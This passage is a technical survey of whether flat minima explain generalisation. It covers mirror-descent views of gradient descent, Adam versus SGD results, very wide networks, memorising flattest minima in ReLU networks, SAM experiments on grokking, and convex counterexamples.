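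Although both descriptions have equally flat minima, gradient descent reaches a different function in each. The starting weights (0.3, 0.1) correspond to p = (0.09, 0.01). Training w ends, as before, at (0.949, 0.316), which is p = (0.9, 0.1). Training p directly keeps p1 − p2 at 0.08, so it ends at p = (0.54, 0.46). If the true rule is y = x1, the test loss is 2p2², which is 0.02 in the first case and 0.42 in the second. Both runs use the same data, starting function and optimiser, and flatness cannot explain the gap in test loss in either description.

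The difference arises because a small step on w changes each p in proportion to its current value. This is the same as adding equal amounts to the logarithms of p1 and p2, so it is a case of mirror descent, which takes gradient steps on a transformed version of the weights. Gunasekar and colleagues prove that mirror descent also ends at the solution closest to its start, but the measure of distance depends on the transformation. *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* (2026) extends the link to models that multiply several weights for each input. With steps of ordinary size, gradient descent on the separate weights acts as a slightly perturbed mirror descent on their product.

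### A regression that Adam gets wrong

Adam, AdaGrad and RMSProp can move along a straight valley because they divide each entry of the gradient by a running measure of that entry's past size. The resulting step need not be a combination of input vectors. *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* (Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues, 2017) uses this to construct a regression problem in which SGD classifies all new examples correctly and the adaptive methods do little better than guessing.

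Each label is +1 with a probability somewhat above one half and −1 otherwise. An example's first input is its own label, and its second and third inputs are always 1. Each remaining input is 1 for a single example and 0 for all others. A positive example has one of these private inputs, and a negative example has five. Only the first input is useful on new data, but the private inputs also help to fit the training set.

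When the weights start at zero, SGD reaches the solution with the smallest norm, while the adaptive methods reach one in which all the weights in use have the same size. Their first step moves each of these weights by the same amount, because dividing a gradient entry by its own size leaves only its sign. Wilson and colleagues chose the numbers of private inputs so that weights of equal size predict the same multiple of the correct label on every training example. The errors therefore shrink at the same rate, the gradient keeps its direction, and the weights stay equal in size until they reach ±¼ and fit the data.

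With six positive and four negative training examples, the two solutions work out as follows.

| | SGD | Adaptive methods |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the first input | 0.756 | 0.25 |
| Weight on each constant input | 0.087 | 0.25 |
| Weight on private inputs, positive examples | 0.070 | 0.25 |
| Weight on private inputs, negative examples | −0.084 | −0.25 |
| Prediction for a new positive example | 0.93 | 0.75 |
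| Prediction for a new negative example | −0.58 | 0.25 |
| Trace of the Hessian | 11.2 | 11.2 |

The adaptive solution gives every new example a positive prediction, so it gets all the negative ones wrong. Neither curvature at the solutions nor sharpness along the path can explain this, because the Hessian is the same at both solutions and at every point the two methods passed through. The two methods produce weights that are small in different senses. SGD's solution has the lower sum of squared weights (0.76 against 1.81), but the adaptive solution's largest weight is smaller (0.25 against 0.756).

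Wilson and colleagues designed the regression problem to be extreme, and it does not show that adaptive methods usually generalise worse. Their evidence for that comes from experiments on four tasks: image classification on CIFAR-10, predicting the text of *War and Peace* character by character, and two kinds of sentence parsing. They tuned the step sizes of every method and ran each experiment from five random starts. The adaptive methods did worse on held-out data, even when their training loss was as low or lower. Curvature varies in these networks, unlike in the regression problem, so flatness could explain the experimental results.

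### Adam and SGD in 2025 and 2026

The 2017 finding was close to common wisdom at the time, but it has not held up as a general rule. Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025), in *Is your batch size the problem?*, recall that until about 2018 practitioners expected SGD with momentum to give better accuracy on new data. Transformer language models then seemed to need Adam from the start. In their experiments, the gap depended heavily on batch size. SGD with momentum fell well behind Adam with batches of 1,024 sequences but matched it with small batches. With batches of 16, it beat Adam on a model with a billion weights.

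Zhang, Islamov and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap*, found the same shift towards Adam at larger batch sizes in models of text, images, DNA and molecules. The batch size at which Adam overtakes SGD varies widely, and some models have no such point. Adam was ahead at every batch size on one DNA task, while SGD was still ahead at 65,536 images on the image network ResNet-50. No single property of the data or the architecture explained the pattern.

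SGD also does well in a newer kind of training, reinforcement learning that rewards language models for answers a program can check. In *Do We Need Adam?* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), plain SGD matched or beat AdamW, the usual variant of Adam, in most comparisons, and in some runs it changed fewer than 0.02% of the weights.

| Setting | Measure | SGD | Adam or AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
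| ResNet-50, ImageNet-21K (Zhang and colleagues) | Training loss | 5.34 | 6.13 |
| Language model, 50 million weights (Zhang and colleagues) | Training loss | 4.00 | 3.68 |
| Qwen3 8B, mostly maths problems (Mukherjee and colleagues) | Mean test score | 55.8 | 55.6 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, HumanEval coding problems (Mukherjee and colleagues) | Solved at first attempt | 49.3% | 44.0% |

Other recent results favour Adam. *Implicit Regularization of Mini-Batch Training in Graph Neural Networks* (2026) found higher test accuracy with Adam in every setting it compared. In *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026), SGD's loss on a small language model was 46% higher than AdamW's.

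Many of these comparisons do not show which interpolating solution each method finds, because Zhang and colleagues mostly measured training loss after a single pass through the data, before either method had fitted the training set. A gap at that stage mainly shows which method lowers the loss faster. When they instead trained a language model for 80 passes over a small collection of stories, both methods brought the training loss close to zero, so it makes sense to ask which interpolating solution each one found.

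*The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is the work closest to Wilson's question, and it reaches nearly the opposite answer. It trained small ReLU networks to separate two classes for which the best boundary is bent. Gradient descent learned a straight boundary that used only one feature, while Adam used both features and came closer to the best boundary. Adam also did better on six benchmarks in which a simple but misleading feature is correlated with the right answer during training. Using more features helped here, although it ruined the adaptive solution in Wilson's regression. Which bias is better depends on the problem, as it did for the two optimisers on the ring.

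For networks, a defender of flatness can point to *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (2025), which proves in specific settings that Adam and SGD reduce different forms of sharpness near a set of minima. This may well contribute to the differences between the two optimisers, but only where curvature varies between minima.

### Very wide networks

A neural network is not linear in its weights, but some very wide ones come close. Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *On the linearity of large non-linear models*, show why with a network that has one layer of m smooth units and a single input x:

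f(x) = (1/√m)(v1σ(w1x) + ... + vmσ(wmx)).

Here σ is a smooth function, each v is fixed at 1 or −1, and training changes only the w's. Each weight affects a single unit, so the matrix of second derivatives of f is diagonal, with entries of order 1/√m. With 10,000 units, the curvature of f is therefore about a hundredth of what it would be with one. The length of the gradient of f does not shrink as m grows, because all m units contribute to it. Liu and colleagues extend the curvature result to deep networks, within any fixed distance of the starting weights.

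The consequence for sharpness follows from a formula that holds for any smooth model. At a perfect fit, the trace of the Hessian of the average squared error is

2 × the average of |∇f|² over the training examples,

where ∇f is the gradient of the model's prediction with respect to the weights. In linear regression, ∇f is just the input vector. On the Mexican-hat ring it is (2w1, 2w2) for the training example, and its squared length of 4 gives the trace of 8. In a very wide network, ∇f hardly changes during training, so all the minima within reach have nearly the same trace.

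*The asymptotic spectrum of the Hessian of DNN throughout training* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2019) proves a stronger version for infinitely wide networks with the squared loss. At a minimum that training reaches, the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues, the sum of their squares and the sums of all their higher powers depend only on the architecture and the training inputs, not on the labels or the random starting weights. Minima far from the starting weights can still have quite different curvature, so this does not make every minimum of a wide network equally flat.

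The minima that training can reach may still give different predictions. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, trained 100 networks with three layers of 8,192 units on the same 128 examples from different random starts. On inputs between two training examples, the networks' predictions varied by about as much as the linear theory predicts. This is the wide-network counterpart of t = (a − b)/2, in that part of the starting function remains after training because no training example constrains it. By Jacot's theorem, these networks should have nearly the same sharpness, so we could not use sharpness to tell which of them predicts best.

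Lee and colleagues prove that, for a small enough step size, the gap between a network's predictions and those of its linear approximation shrinks like 1/√n as the width n grows. The approximation also tracked a wide convolutional network on all of CIFAR-10. But the error grows with the amount of training data, and they caution that some layers of modern networks may be far from the linear regime. Liu and colleagues show that even a wide network is generally not close to linear if it has a nonlinear function at the output or one narrow layer in the middle.

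Minima can also differ in flatness when a network learns features, meaning that its hidden units change how they respond to the inputs. ∇f then changes during training, by different amounts on the way to different minima. On the Mexican-hat surface, symmetry keeps the length of ∇f the same at every minimum despite such changes, but ordinary networks lack such a symmetry.

Noci, Meterez and colleagues (2024), in *Super Consistency of Neural Network Landscapes and Learning Rate Transfer*, compared two ways of scaling up a network. Under the scaling that leads to the linear regime, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of products between the examples' gradients stayed closer to its starting value in wider networks. Under a scaling that preserves feature learning, that eigenvalue kept changing at every width, and the largest eigenvalue of the loss Hessian rose during training to a level that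 hardly depended on width, often close to 2 divided by the step size. The step size in these networks influences the sharpness of the region where training ends, whereas in linear regression it affects only whether and how fast gradient descent converges.

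## Can a neural network's flattest minima include ones that only memorise?

They can. Wen and colleagues prove that some of the flattest minima of a two-layer ReLU network fit every training example and fail on every other input. Sharpness varies between this network's minima, unlike on the ring or in linear regression, so a method that seeks flat minima can steer training towards some minima over others. But networks that have learned the rule behind the data and networks that have only memorised the training set can both have the lowest sharpness.

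In their task, each input x is a list of d numbers, each 1 or −1, and the label y = x1x2 is 1 if the first two numbers agree and −1 if they differ. The other d − 2 numbers are irrelevant. Most of the experiments use d = 30 and 100 training examples, out of 2^30 (about 1.07 billion) possible inputs.

The network is

f(x) = a1·relu(w1·x + b1) + ... + am·relu(wm·x + bm),

where relu(t) is t if t is positive and 0 otherwise. Each w here is a list of d weights, and each b is a bias, a number that sets how large w·x must be before the unit switches on. The bias turns out to matter a great deal.

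### The lowest possible trace

The training loss is the average of (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² over the n training examples. Differentiating it twice with respect to the weights gives the Hessian

(2/n) Σ [∇f(xᵢ)∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ + (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)∇²f(xᵢ)].

At an interpolating solution f(xᵢ) = yᵢ, so the second term vanishes. The trace of ∇f∇fᵀ is the squared length of ∇f, which leaves

trace = (2/n) Σ |∇f(xᵢ)|².

This is the formula used earlier for very wide networks. It means an interpolating solution has a low trace when small changes to the weights barely affect its predictions on the training examples.

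To find out how small |∇f|² can be, Wen and colleagues append a 1 to the input x and call the result x′, so that the bias becomes one more weight. Write hⱼ for the output of unit j. If the unit is on, the derivative of f with respect to aⱼ is hⱼ, and the derivatives with respect to the unit's incoming weights and bias are aⱼx′. If the unit is off, all of these derivatives are zero. Therefore

|∇f|² = the sum of hⱼ² + aⱼ²|x′|² over the units that are on.

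For any two numbers, p² + q² is at least 2pq, so each term in this sum is at least 2|x′||aⱼhⱼ|. The products aⱼhⱼ add up to the prediction, which is y at a perfect fit. This gives the bound

|∇f(x)|² ≥ 2|x′||y|.

A network reaches the bound if hⱼ = |aⱼ||x′| for every unit that is on, and if all those units push the prediction in the same direction. The first condition makes the prediction equally sensitive to the weights in both layers. In this task |x′| = √(d+1) and |y| = 1, so no interpolating solution can have a trace below 4√(d+1), which is about 22.3 for 30 inputs.

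### One unit for each training example

A network can reach this minimum by giving each training example a unit of its own. Harwani (2026), in *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?*, writes out a simple version of the construction. The unit for example xᵢ has

w = r·xᵢ, b = −r(d − 1) and a = yᵢ/r,

for some positive number r. At xᵢ itself, w·xᵢ is rd, so the unit's output is rd − r(d − 1) = r and the prediction is yᵢ. Any other input differs from xᵢ in at least one place, which lowers w·x to r(d − 2) or less. Then w·x + b is at most −r and the unit stays off.

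So exactly one unit is on at each training example, with h = r and |a| = 1/r. The balance condition becomes r = √(d+1)/r, so r = (d+1)^(1/4), or about 2.36 for 30 inputs. With this value of r, the memorising network has the lowest possible trace.

On any input outside the training set, no unit is on and the network outputs 0. Wen and colleagues count this as an error because 0 is neither positive nor negative, so the error rate over all possible inputs is 1 − n/2^d. With 100 training examples and 30 input dimensions, this is more than 99.9999%. The squared test loss is almost exactly 1, the same as for a model that always predicts zero. More data would hardly help, because the network would need about 537 million examples to get half of all possible inputs right.

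The construction works for any training set in which a hyperplane can separate each input from all the others, and Wen and colleagues extend it to networks of any depth with a bias in the first layer. Such hyperplanes are easy to find when the inputs have many dimensions, because the data are spread thinly. *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (2025) finds a related weakness in flat two-layer networks. They use units that rarely switch on but have large weights, so the guarantee that flatness gives becomes exponentially weaker as the input dimension grows.

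Some of the flattest minima generalise even worse than the memorising network. Suppose the first layer has a bias and we add spare units that are off at every training example. The trace depends only on ∇f at those examples, where the new units contribute nothing, so it stays at its minimum whatever they do elsewhere. They could therefore make the network give confident wrong answers on unseen inputs.

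### Four units that compute the rule

The second solution needs only four units, one for each combination of the first two inputs. The unit for the combination (z1, z2) has

w = (r·z1, r·z2, 0, ..., 0), b = −r and a = z1z2/r.

If an input starts with z1 and z2, the unit outputs r + r − r = r. If either of the first two coordinates differs, w·x + b is at most −r and the unit is off. Each input therefore turns on exactly one of the four units, and the network predicts x1x2, the correct label, for all of the billion inputs.

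The active unit again has h = r and |a| = 1/r, so the balance condition is unchanged and r = (d+1)^(1/4) again gives a trace of 22.3. The paper prints r = (d² + 1)^(1/4), which must be a slip. For 30 inputs, that would give r ≈ 5.48 and a trace of about 62, nearly three times the minimum. *A Unified Stability Analysis of SAM vs SGD* (Chang and Khanna, 2025) studies the same task and network and also finds that the trace is lowest at r = (d+1)^(1/4). The theorem holds with the corrected value.

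Chang and Khanna describe a family of networks between these two extremes. A network can use the first C inputs instead of the first two, with one unit for each of their 2^C combinations. All of these networks compute the rule, and those with the same r have the same trace. With C = 2 the network has four units, and with C = 30 it is a lookup table with about a billion units. The trace therefore depends neither on whether a network is correct nor on how complex a correct network is.

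### The largest eigenvalue favours memorising

If sharpness is measured by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian instead, the minima are no longer equally flat, and those that memorise are flatter than those that learn the rule. Wen and colleagues do not make this comparison, but it follows from their constructions.

In the memorising network, the output on each training example depends on the weights of a different unit, so the gradients ∇f(xᵢ) are perpendicular to one another. The trace, 22.3, is then split evenly over n = 100 eigenvalues, so each is about 0.22. Harwani derives the same formula, apart from a factor of 2 because his loss is half as large.

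In the four-unit network, many examples share a unit and their gradients overlap. Suppose each combination of the first two inputs occurs 25 times among the 100 examples. The gradients of these 25 examples agree in the entries for the output weight, the two relevant inputs and the bias. The squared length of this common part is r² + 3/r², or about 6.1. The curvature in the common direction is therefore (2/100) × 25 × 6.1, or about 3.05, and the largest eigenvalue is at least this high.

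Measured by the Hessian's largest eigenvalue, no interpolating solution is flatter than the memorising network. The Hessian is a sum of n terms that each curve the surface in one direction, so it has at most n nonzero eigenvalues. The largest can't be below their average, which is at least 4√(d+1)/n, and the memorising network's largest eigenvalue equals this bound. With 1,000 examples it would fall to 0.022, while the four-unit network's would stay near 3.

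| For 30 inputs and 100 examples | One unit per example | Four units |
|---|---|---|
| Trace of the Hessian | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| Largest eigenvalue | 0.22 | about 3 |
| Highest rise in loss within a distance of 0.1 | about 0.001 | about 0.016 |
| Sum of squared weights | about 485,000 | 68 |
| Error over all possible inputs | over 99.9999% | 0% |

This ranking arises because a small change to a unit that 25 examples rely on disturbs all 25 predictions. But reusing a unit across examples is also what lets the network generalise, so for these two solutions the largest eigenvalue penalises the feature we want a measure to reward.

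Weight size does separate the two networks correctly, by a huge margin. Harwani proves that, for a fixed r and a fixed number of inputs in use, the rule always has the smaller weights once there are enough training examples. The exact margin shouldn't be taken too seriously, because the memorising units above have very large weights to keep them off at every other possible input. Memorising only requires them to stay off at the other 99 training inputs.

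### Without a bias, flatness does imply generalisation

Removing the biases changes the result, because the network can no longer have a unit that is on for only one example. A unit without a bias is on when w·x is positive, so if it is on for x, it is off for −x. Each unit is therefore on for about half of all inputs.

Wen and colleagues prove that, for this architecture, with high probability every flattest minimum generalises if the number of training examples, n, is at least of order d·log d. The expected squared error is then at most of order d/n, apart from logarithmic factors.

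The proof has three steps:

1. Every unit is on for a sizeable share of the training examples. The trace is therefore the same, up to constant factors, as the sum of |wⱼ|² + d·aⱼ² over the units.
2. Some interpolating solution with small weights exists, because a small network can compute the rule. The flattest minima must have small weights too, in the sense that the sum of |wⱼ||aⱼ| stays below a constant that doesn't depend on d.
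3. Networks with a bounded sum of this kind have little capacity to fit random labels, and a standard theorem turns this into a bound on the test loss.

Without biases, flatness works here because it forces the weights to be small. It no longer does so once the network has biases. A unit in the memorising network has incoming weights and a bias with a combined length of about 70, but they affect only one training example in a hundred, so they add very little to the trace.

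This is a nontrivial success for the flatness explanation. Wen and colleagues cite an earlier result that networks in the linear regime need on the order of d² examples for the same task, while the flattest minima need only slightly more than order d. The theorem leaves its constants unspecified, however, so whether 100 examples are enough for 30 inputs had to be tested by experiment.

### Two kinds of normalisation

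Wen and colleagues also study two architectures that rescale the outputs of the hidden units. Both have biases and are simplified versions of layers that are common in large networks.

Their version of batch normalisation divides each unit's output by its root mean square over the training set, then multiplies it by a learned factor. They prove that a near-flattest interpolating solution computes the rule almost exactly on every input and is almost unaffected by the irrelevant input variables. The theorem covers near-flattest solutions because the network never reaches the lowest trace and only approaches it as its first-layer weights grow without bound.

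Memorising no longer gives the flattest minima. A unit that is on for only one example in 100 has a small root mean square, and dividing by it raises the unit's signal on that example to 10 times what it would be if the root mean square were 1. This makes the prediction very sensitive to the learned factor and the output weight, so the trace of the memorising network cannot fall below 4√n, which is 40. The trace of the four-unit network can approach 8, because each of its units is on for a quarter of the examples.

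The proof assumes an unusually regular training set. Every setting of the irrelevant inputs in the set must appear with all four combinations of the first two inputs, and these settings must also be varied enough. Wen and colleagues suspect that the condition is mainly technical, since their experiment succeeded without it.

Layer normalisation brings the tie back. The simplified version takes the list h of all the unit outputs for a single input and divides it by its length, so the prediction is a·h/|h|. The gradient with respect to the output weights a is h/|h|, whose length is always 1. The trace is therefore at least 2. (The layer stops rescaling when |h| falls below a tiny threshold, but this doesn't lower the minimum.)

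If only one unit is on, h/|h| has a 1 for that unit and zeros elsewhere, however large the unit's output is. Small changes to the first layer then don't change the prediction, and the trace is exactly 2. This is true of both the network that memorises with one unit per example and the network that uses four units for the rule, so both are again among the flattest minima. Measured by the largest eigenvalue, the memorising network is again flatter, at 0.02 against 0.5 when the four combinations are equally common.

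### Which of these minima SAM finds

The theorems establish which flattest minima exist, but not which ones training reaches. To find out, Wen and colleagues trained networks with 500 hidden units using SAM, computing each step from a single training example. In theory, this version of SAM lowers the trace of the Hessian, whereas full-batch SAM lowers its largest eigenvalue.

| Two-layer network | Do all the flattest minima generalise? | Does SAM generalise? |
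|---|---|---|
| No bias | Yes | Yes |
| Bias | No | No |
| Bias and simplified batch normalisation | Yes, including near-flattest ones | Yes |
| Bias and simplified layer normalisation | No | Yes |

When the network had no bias, SAM and ordinary gradient descent with weight decay, a penalty that steadily shrinks the weights, both reached perfect test accuracy. With batch normalisation, SAM found nearly the four-unit solution. The largest unit had weights of 18.581 and −18.582 on the two relevant inputs, and its weights on the other 28 inputs had a combined length of 0.02. The next three units covered the other three combinations of signs.

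With a bias and no normalisation, SAM ended at a much flatter minimum than gradient descent with weight decay, but its test accuracy was much worse. It even began to fall after about 4,000 passes through the data, although training continued for hundreds of thousands more. With layer normalisation, SAM generalised almost perfectly. (Two of the paper's section titles have these outcomes the wrong way round, but its text and figures are clear.)

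The layer-normalised network can lower its sharpness by making its first-layer weights larger, which might have confounded the result. So Wen and colleagues repeated the run with the norm of those weights and biases capped at 10, and SAM still generalised. Both runs used SAM, so they don't show whether ordinary gradient descent would have generalised equally well.

These last two architectures are the most informative pair. They share the same data and training method, and in both, memorising networks and networks that compute the rule reach the same lowest trace. Yet SAM succeeds in only one. The trace can't explain the difference, because it favours neither solution in either architecture. Wen and colleagues had expected SAM to fail wherever a flattest minimum could fail to generalise, and they conclude that it must rely on some further mechanism, which they don't identify.

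It is less clear how far the results extend. SAM also failed in a three-layer network with a bias, and in a two-layer network with a smooth version of ReLU, for which no one has proved that memorising flattest minima exist. On a different task, with inputs drawn from a 10-dimensional ball and labels |x1| − |x2|, the network without a bias again did much better than the one with a bias. The main results also held with a logistic loss and softened labels. However, these are all small artificial problems, and 500 hidden units is very few for a modern network.

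The theorems concern the lowest trace among all interpolating solutions, but the experiments use SAM, and the theory of SAM shows only that it lowers sharpness locally. Wen and colleagues assume that SAM reaches the global minimum of sharpness. This seems reasonable here, since they report that it came close to the lower bound in every experiment where they could calculate the bound exactly.

### Could stability favour the rule?

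Chang and Khanna offer a possible mechanism, arguing that among minima with the same trace, SGD tends to reach simple solutions because they are more stable, and that SAM has this tendency even more strongly. A minimum is stable for a given step size if small deviations from it shrink during training. Their argument centres on coherence, a measure of how much the gradients of different training examples overlap. Coherence is high when many examples share a unit, as in the four-unit network.

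However, this doesn't seem to separate the two solutions. The critical step size in their condition for SGD to leave a minimum is proportional to the coherence divided by the largest eigenvalue. Sharing units raises both by the same factor, so the ratio is the same for the memorising network and the four-unit network.

A direct calculation for the loss used by Wen and colleagues agrees. When each SGD step uses one example, both minima become unstable at a step size of about 0.09, because every training gradient has the same length in both networks. When each step uses the full training set, the limit is 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue, which is about 9 for the memorising network and 0.65 for the four-unit network that implements the rule. At step sizes between these two limits, full-batch gradient descent could settle at the memorising solution but not at the rule.

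Chang and Khanna's experiments don't settle the matter either. To study full training runs, they trained a network with 10 hidden units on 50 examples, so it could not give each example its own unit. In these runs, SAM produced slightly simpler features than SGD but also roughly halved the coherence, contrary to the theory's prediction that SAM favours coherent solutions.

Harwani proves that at some scales the memorising solution is stable under gradient descent but not under SAM, and suggests that SAM therefore helps training escape it. But the theorem compares the two methods only at that minimum, so it doesn't show which minimum SAM would leave first. In the full-batch setting he analyses, higher curvature always makes a minimum less stable, so at the same scale SAM, like gradient descent, would leave the four-unit solution before the memorising one.

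### SAM with and without weight decay

Another possible explanation for SAM's failure in the network with biases is that it ran without weight decay, which the more successful gradient descent used. The rule needs much smaller weights than memorising does, so weight decay could have made the difference.

Harwani separated the two factors in small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Harwani trained the networks to add two numbers modulo 97 or 113, using 30% of the possible pairs. Networks trained on this task often show grokking, which means they fit the training data early but begin to generalise much later and quite suddenly. The experiments compared SAM alone, weight decay alone, both and neither, with a range of SAM radii and five random starts for each setting.

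| Training method | Runs | Share that reached 99% accuracy on new pairs |
|---|---|---|
| No SAM, no weight decay | 20 | 0% |
| SAM alone | 180 | 0% |
| Weight decay, with or without SAM | 200 | 99% |

SAM alone left average accuracy on new pairs between about 28% and 45%, although its minima were usually far flatter than those found with weight decay. For example, in the one-layer network for addition modulo 113, the average largest eigenvalue was 0.00003 for SAM with a radius of 0.5 and 0.055 for weight decay alone. These experiments used full-batch training, so the results fit the calculation above, in which minima that only memorise are flatter as measured by the largest eigenvalue.

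The sharpness figures need some caution because Harwani used cross-entropy loss, which keeps falling as a network becomes more confident in the correct training labels. *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?* (2025) shows for the closely related logistic loss that the largest eigenvalue approaches zero as confidence grows, even when the network has fitted noisy labels. Some of the extra flatness under SAM may therefore reflect confidence rather than a different kind of solution. This doesn't affect the main finding that none of the 180 runs with SAM alone learned to add.

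SAM did help once weight decay was present, but only by speeding up generalisation, which weight decay produced by itself in these experiments. In the best case, a one-layer network learning addition modulo 97, SAM cut the average time to generalise from about 11,200 passes through the data to 2,800. Each SAM step takes twice as much computation, so the total computation fell by roughly half.

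## Can a flat minimum generalise worse than a sharp one?

Yes, even on a convex loss surface. *Flat Minima and Generalization* (Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren, 2026) constructs a training loss with a minimum that has no curvature but does badly on new examples, and a sharper minimum whose test loss is zero. The memorising ReLU networks, by contrast, were only as flat as the rule when measured by the trace.

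The setting is stochastic convex optimisation, which theorists often use to study how well training methods generalise. The n training examples are drawn at random from a fixed distribution. Each example z has a loss f(w, z), and the test loss is the average of f(w, z) over the whole distribution. The losses are never negative, and they are convex, meaning that a straight line between two points on the surface never passes below it. Every local minimum of a convex surface is also a global one. The losses are also β-smooth, meaning that their curvature never exceeds β.

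Schliserman and colleagues call a minimum ρ-flat if the loss is exactly zero at every point within a distance ρ of it, which is a much stricter condition than low curvature. (SAM's radius, earlier written ρ, is r from here on.) The Hessian at such a minimum is zero, and so is the highest loss within any radius up to ρ.

### A feature missing from the training data

In their construction, an example is a list of 2ⁿ features, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The model has one weight for each feature and one extra weight, u. For a given example, let

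s = √(z1w1² + z2w2² + ... + u²),

which is the length of the weight vector once we ignore the weights whose features are 0. The loss is

f(w, z) = ½ · max(s − ρ, 0)².

It is zero as long as s is at most ρ, and beyond that it rises like a parabola with curvature 1. The argument then has four steps:

1. Some feature is probably missing from the training data. Any one feature is 0 in all n examples with probability 1/2ⁿ, and there are 2ⁿ features, so at least one is missing with a probability of about 63% or more. For example, with n = 2 the training examples might be (1, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0), which never show the fourth feature.
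2. Set the weight of the missing feature to 1 and all the others to 0. The training loss ignores this weight, so s = 0 on every training example. A shift of length ρ or less cannot raise s above ρ, so the minimum is ρ-flat.
3. A new example has the missing feature with probability ½, and its loss is then ½(1 − ρ)². The test loss is therefore ¼(1 − ρ)², or about 0.20 for ρ = 0.1. The problem only allows weight vectors of length at most 1, and none of them has a test loss more than twice as high.
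4. Now set u = ρ and all the other weights to 0. Then s = ρ on every possible example, so the training loss and the test loss are both zero. But raising u by δ raises the training loss by ½δ², which is as steep as a curvature of 1 permits.

The sharp minimum lies at the edge of a flat floor, and lowering u slightly keeps the loss at zero. Another ρ-flat minimum lies in the middle of the floor, where all weights are zero, and its test loss is also zero. Sliding the whole surface along the missing feature's axis leaves it unchanged, as with the straight valley in linear regression, so this good minimum and the bad one are equally flat. The construction therefore proves that a flat minimum can generalise worse than a sharp one, but not that the flattest minima are all bad. Schliserman and colleagues leave open whether a convex problem exists in which every flat minimum generalises poorly.

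The number of weights also has to grow exponentially with the number of examples. For 100 examples, the model needs about 10³⁰ weights, far more than any real network has. If we fix the number of features at 1,024, 10 training examples leave an average of one feature missing and 20 leave an average of only 0.001, so ten more examples would almost certainly remove the bad minimum.

### Can a search for flatness lead to the bad minimum?

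Flat minima that generalise well also exist, and a training method might find them. Schliserman and colleagues test whether sharpness-aware gradient descent (SA-GD), an idealised version of SAM, does so. At each step, SA-GD finds the exact point of highest loss within a distance r of the current weights and applies the gradient from there.

SA-GD does reach flat minima. Let D be the distance from the starting weights to a ρ-flat minimum, and average the weights over T steps of size η, with η at most 1/(4β). The highest training loss within r of this average is then at most

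D²/(ηT) + 4β · max(r − ρ, 0)².

If r exceeds ρ by no more than about 1/√T, this bound shrinks in proportion to 1/T. But with suitable settings, there is a problem on which SA-GD's test loss is at least of order η²(r − ρ)²T.

The proof changes the earlier construction. Each feature is now 1 or −1 and has T weights instead of one, and a weight counts towards s only if it has the same sign as its feature. With probability above one half, some feature is 1 in every training example. Training starts with all weights at zero.

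The worst shift raises one of this feature's weights by r, and the gradient there has length r − ρ. SA-GD therefore moves the unshifted weight to −η(r − ρ). A negative weight adds no loss on the training data, where the feature is always 1. At the next step, the worst shift raises a different weight, because the first one now starts below zero. After T steps, all T of the feature's weights have moved, and together they have length η(r − ρ)√T. On a new example where the feature is −1, they all add to the loss.

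With η = 0.25, T = 10,000, ρ = 0.1 and r = 0.14, this length is 1, and the final weights have a test loss of about 0.20. The training loss is zero within 0.1 of these weights and at most 0.0008 within 0.14. Ordinary gradient descent would stay at the starting point, where the gradient and the test loss are both zero.

Shifting u by r raises the training loss exactly as much as the harmful shift does, and the proof assumes that SA-GD always breaks this tie in favour of the harmful shift. If SA-GD shifted u at the first step instead, it would keep shifting u and stay close to zero, where the test loss is zero. The assumption looks artificial, but it could be avoided by giving u slightly less influence on the loss, so that the harmful shift raises the training loss the most.

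SAM, which takes a single uphill step of length r, may fail to find a flat minimum. On the loss ½ · max(w, 0)², SAM started at w = 0 stays there because the gradient is zero, even though the loss rises to ½r² within a distance r. The minimum at w = −0.5 is flat for a distance of 0.5 in both directions. Ordinary gradient descent also stays at 0 when started there, so this example doesn't favour it over SAM.

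The lower bound on SAM's test loss is of order η²r²T. The proof relies on SAM's uphill move having length r however small the gradient is. Schliserman and colleagues add a tiny slope at the starting point, which SAM turns into a move of length r. The resulting step moves one weight by about ηr in a direction that the training examples don't constrain, and this creates a tiny slope for the next weight. This repeats for about T steps. Because the proof covers only ρ = 0, it shows that SAM can generalise badly but not that it can do so at a perfectly flat minimum.

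### Comparison with ordinary gradient descent

Ordinary gradient descent cannot fail like this when the loss is smooth and convex and some weights fit the data perfectly. *Beyond Lipschitz* (Nikolakakis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2022) proves that its test loss is then at most of order 1/n after n steps of size 1/(2β), and cites the same rate for SGD. Schliserman and colleagues describe this rate as optimal. The proofs use stability, meaning that replacing one training example changes the final weights only slightly. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Stability and Generalization for Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) gave the first stability-based proof of fast rates for SGD on data with little noise.

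| Method | Test loss | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, SGD | at most of order 1/n, on every such problem | n steps of size 1/(2β) |
| SA-GD | at least of order η²(r − ρ)²T, on some problem | η(r − ρ)√T between 3ρ and 1; about 2ⁿT weights |
| SAM | at least of order η²r²T, on some problem | ρ = 0; ηr√T at most ½; about 2ⁿT weights |

The lower bounds stay constant as training goes on only if the radius is large enough. With η near 1/β, r must exceed ρ by about 1/√T for SA-GD and must be about 1/√T for SAM. Making r − ρ ten times smaller would lower the SA-GD bound by a factor of 100. SAM's bound also stays constant if r is fixed and η is about 1/√T, but the general guarantee on SAM's training loss is then weak because it includes the term 4βr².

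Schliserman and colleagues also prove upper bounds. After n steps with η near 1/β, and r no more than about 1/√n above ρ, both methods have a test loss of at most order β/n + βr²n. For 10,000 examples and β = 1, the second term is 1 if r = 0.01, which guarantees very little. If r = 0.0001, it is 0.0001, the same as the first term. A small enough radius therefore restores the rate of ordinary gradient descent, but it also makes the method nearly the same as gradient descent.

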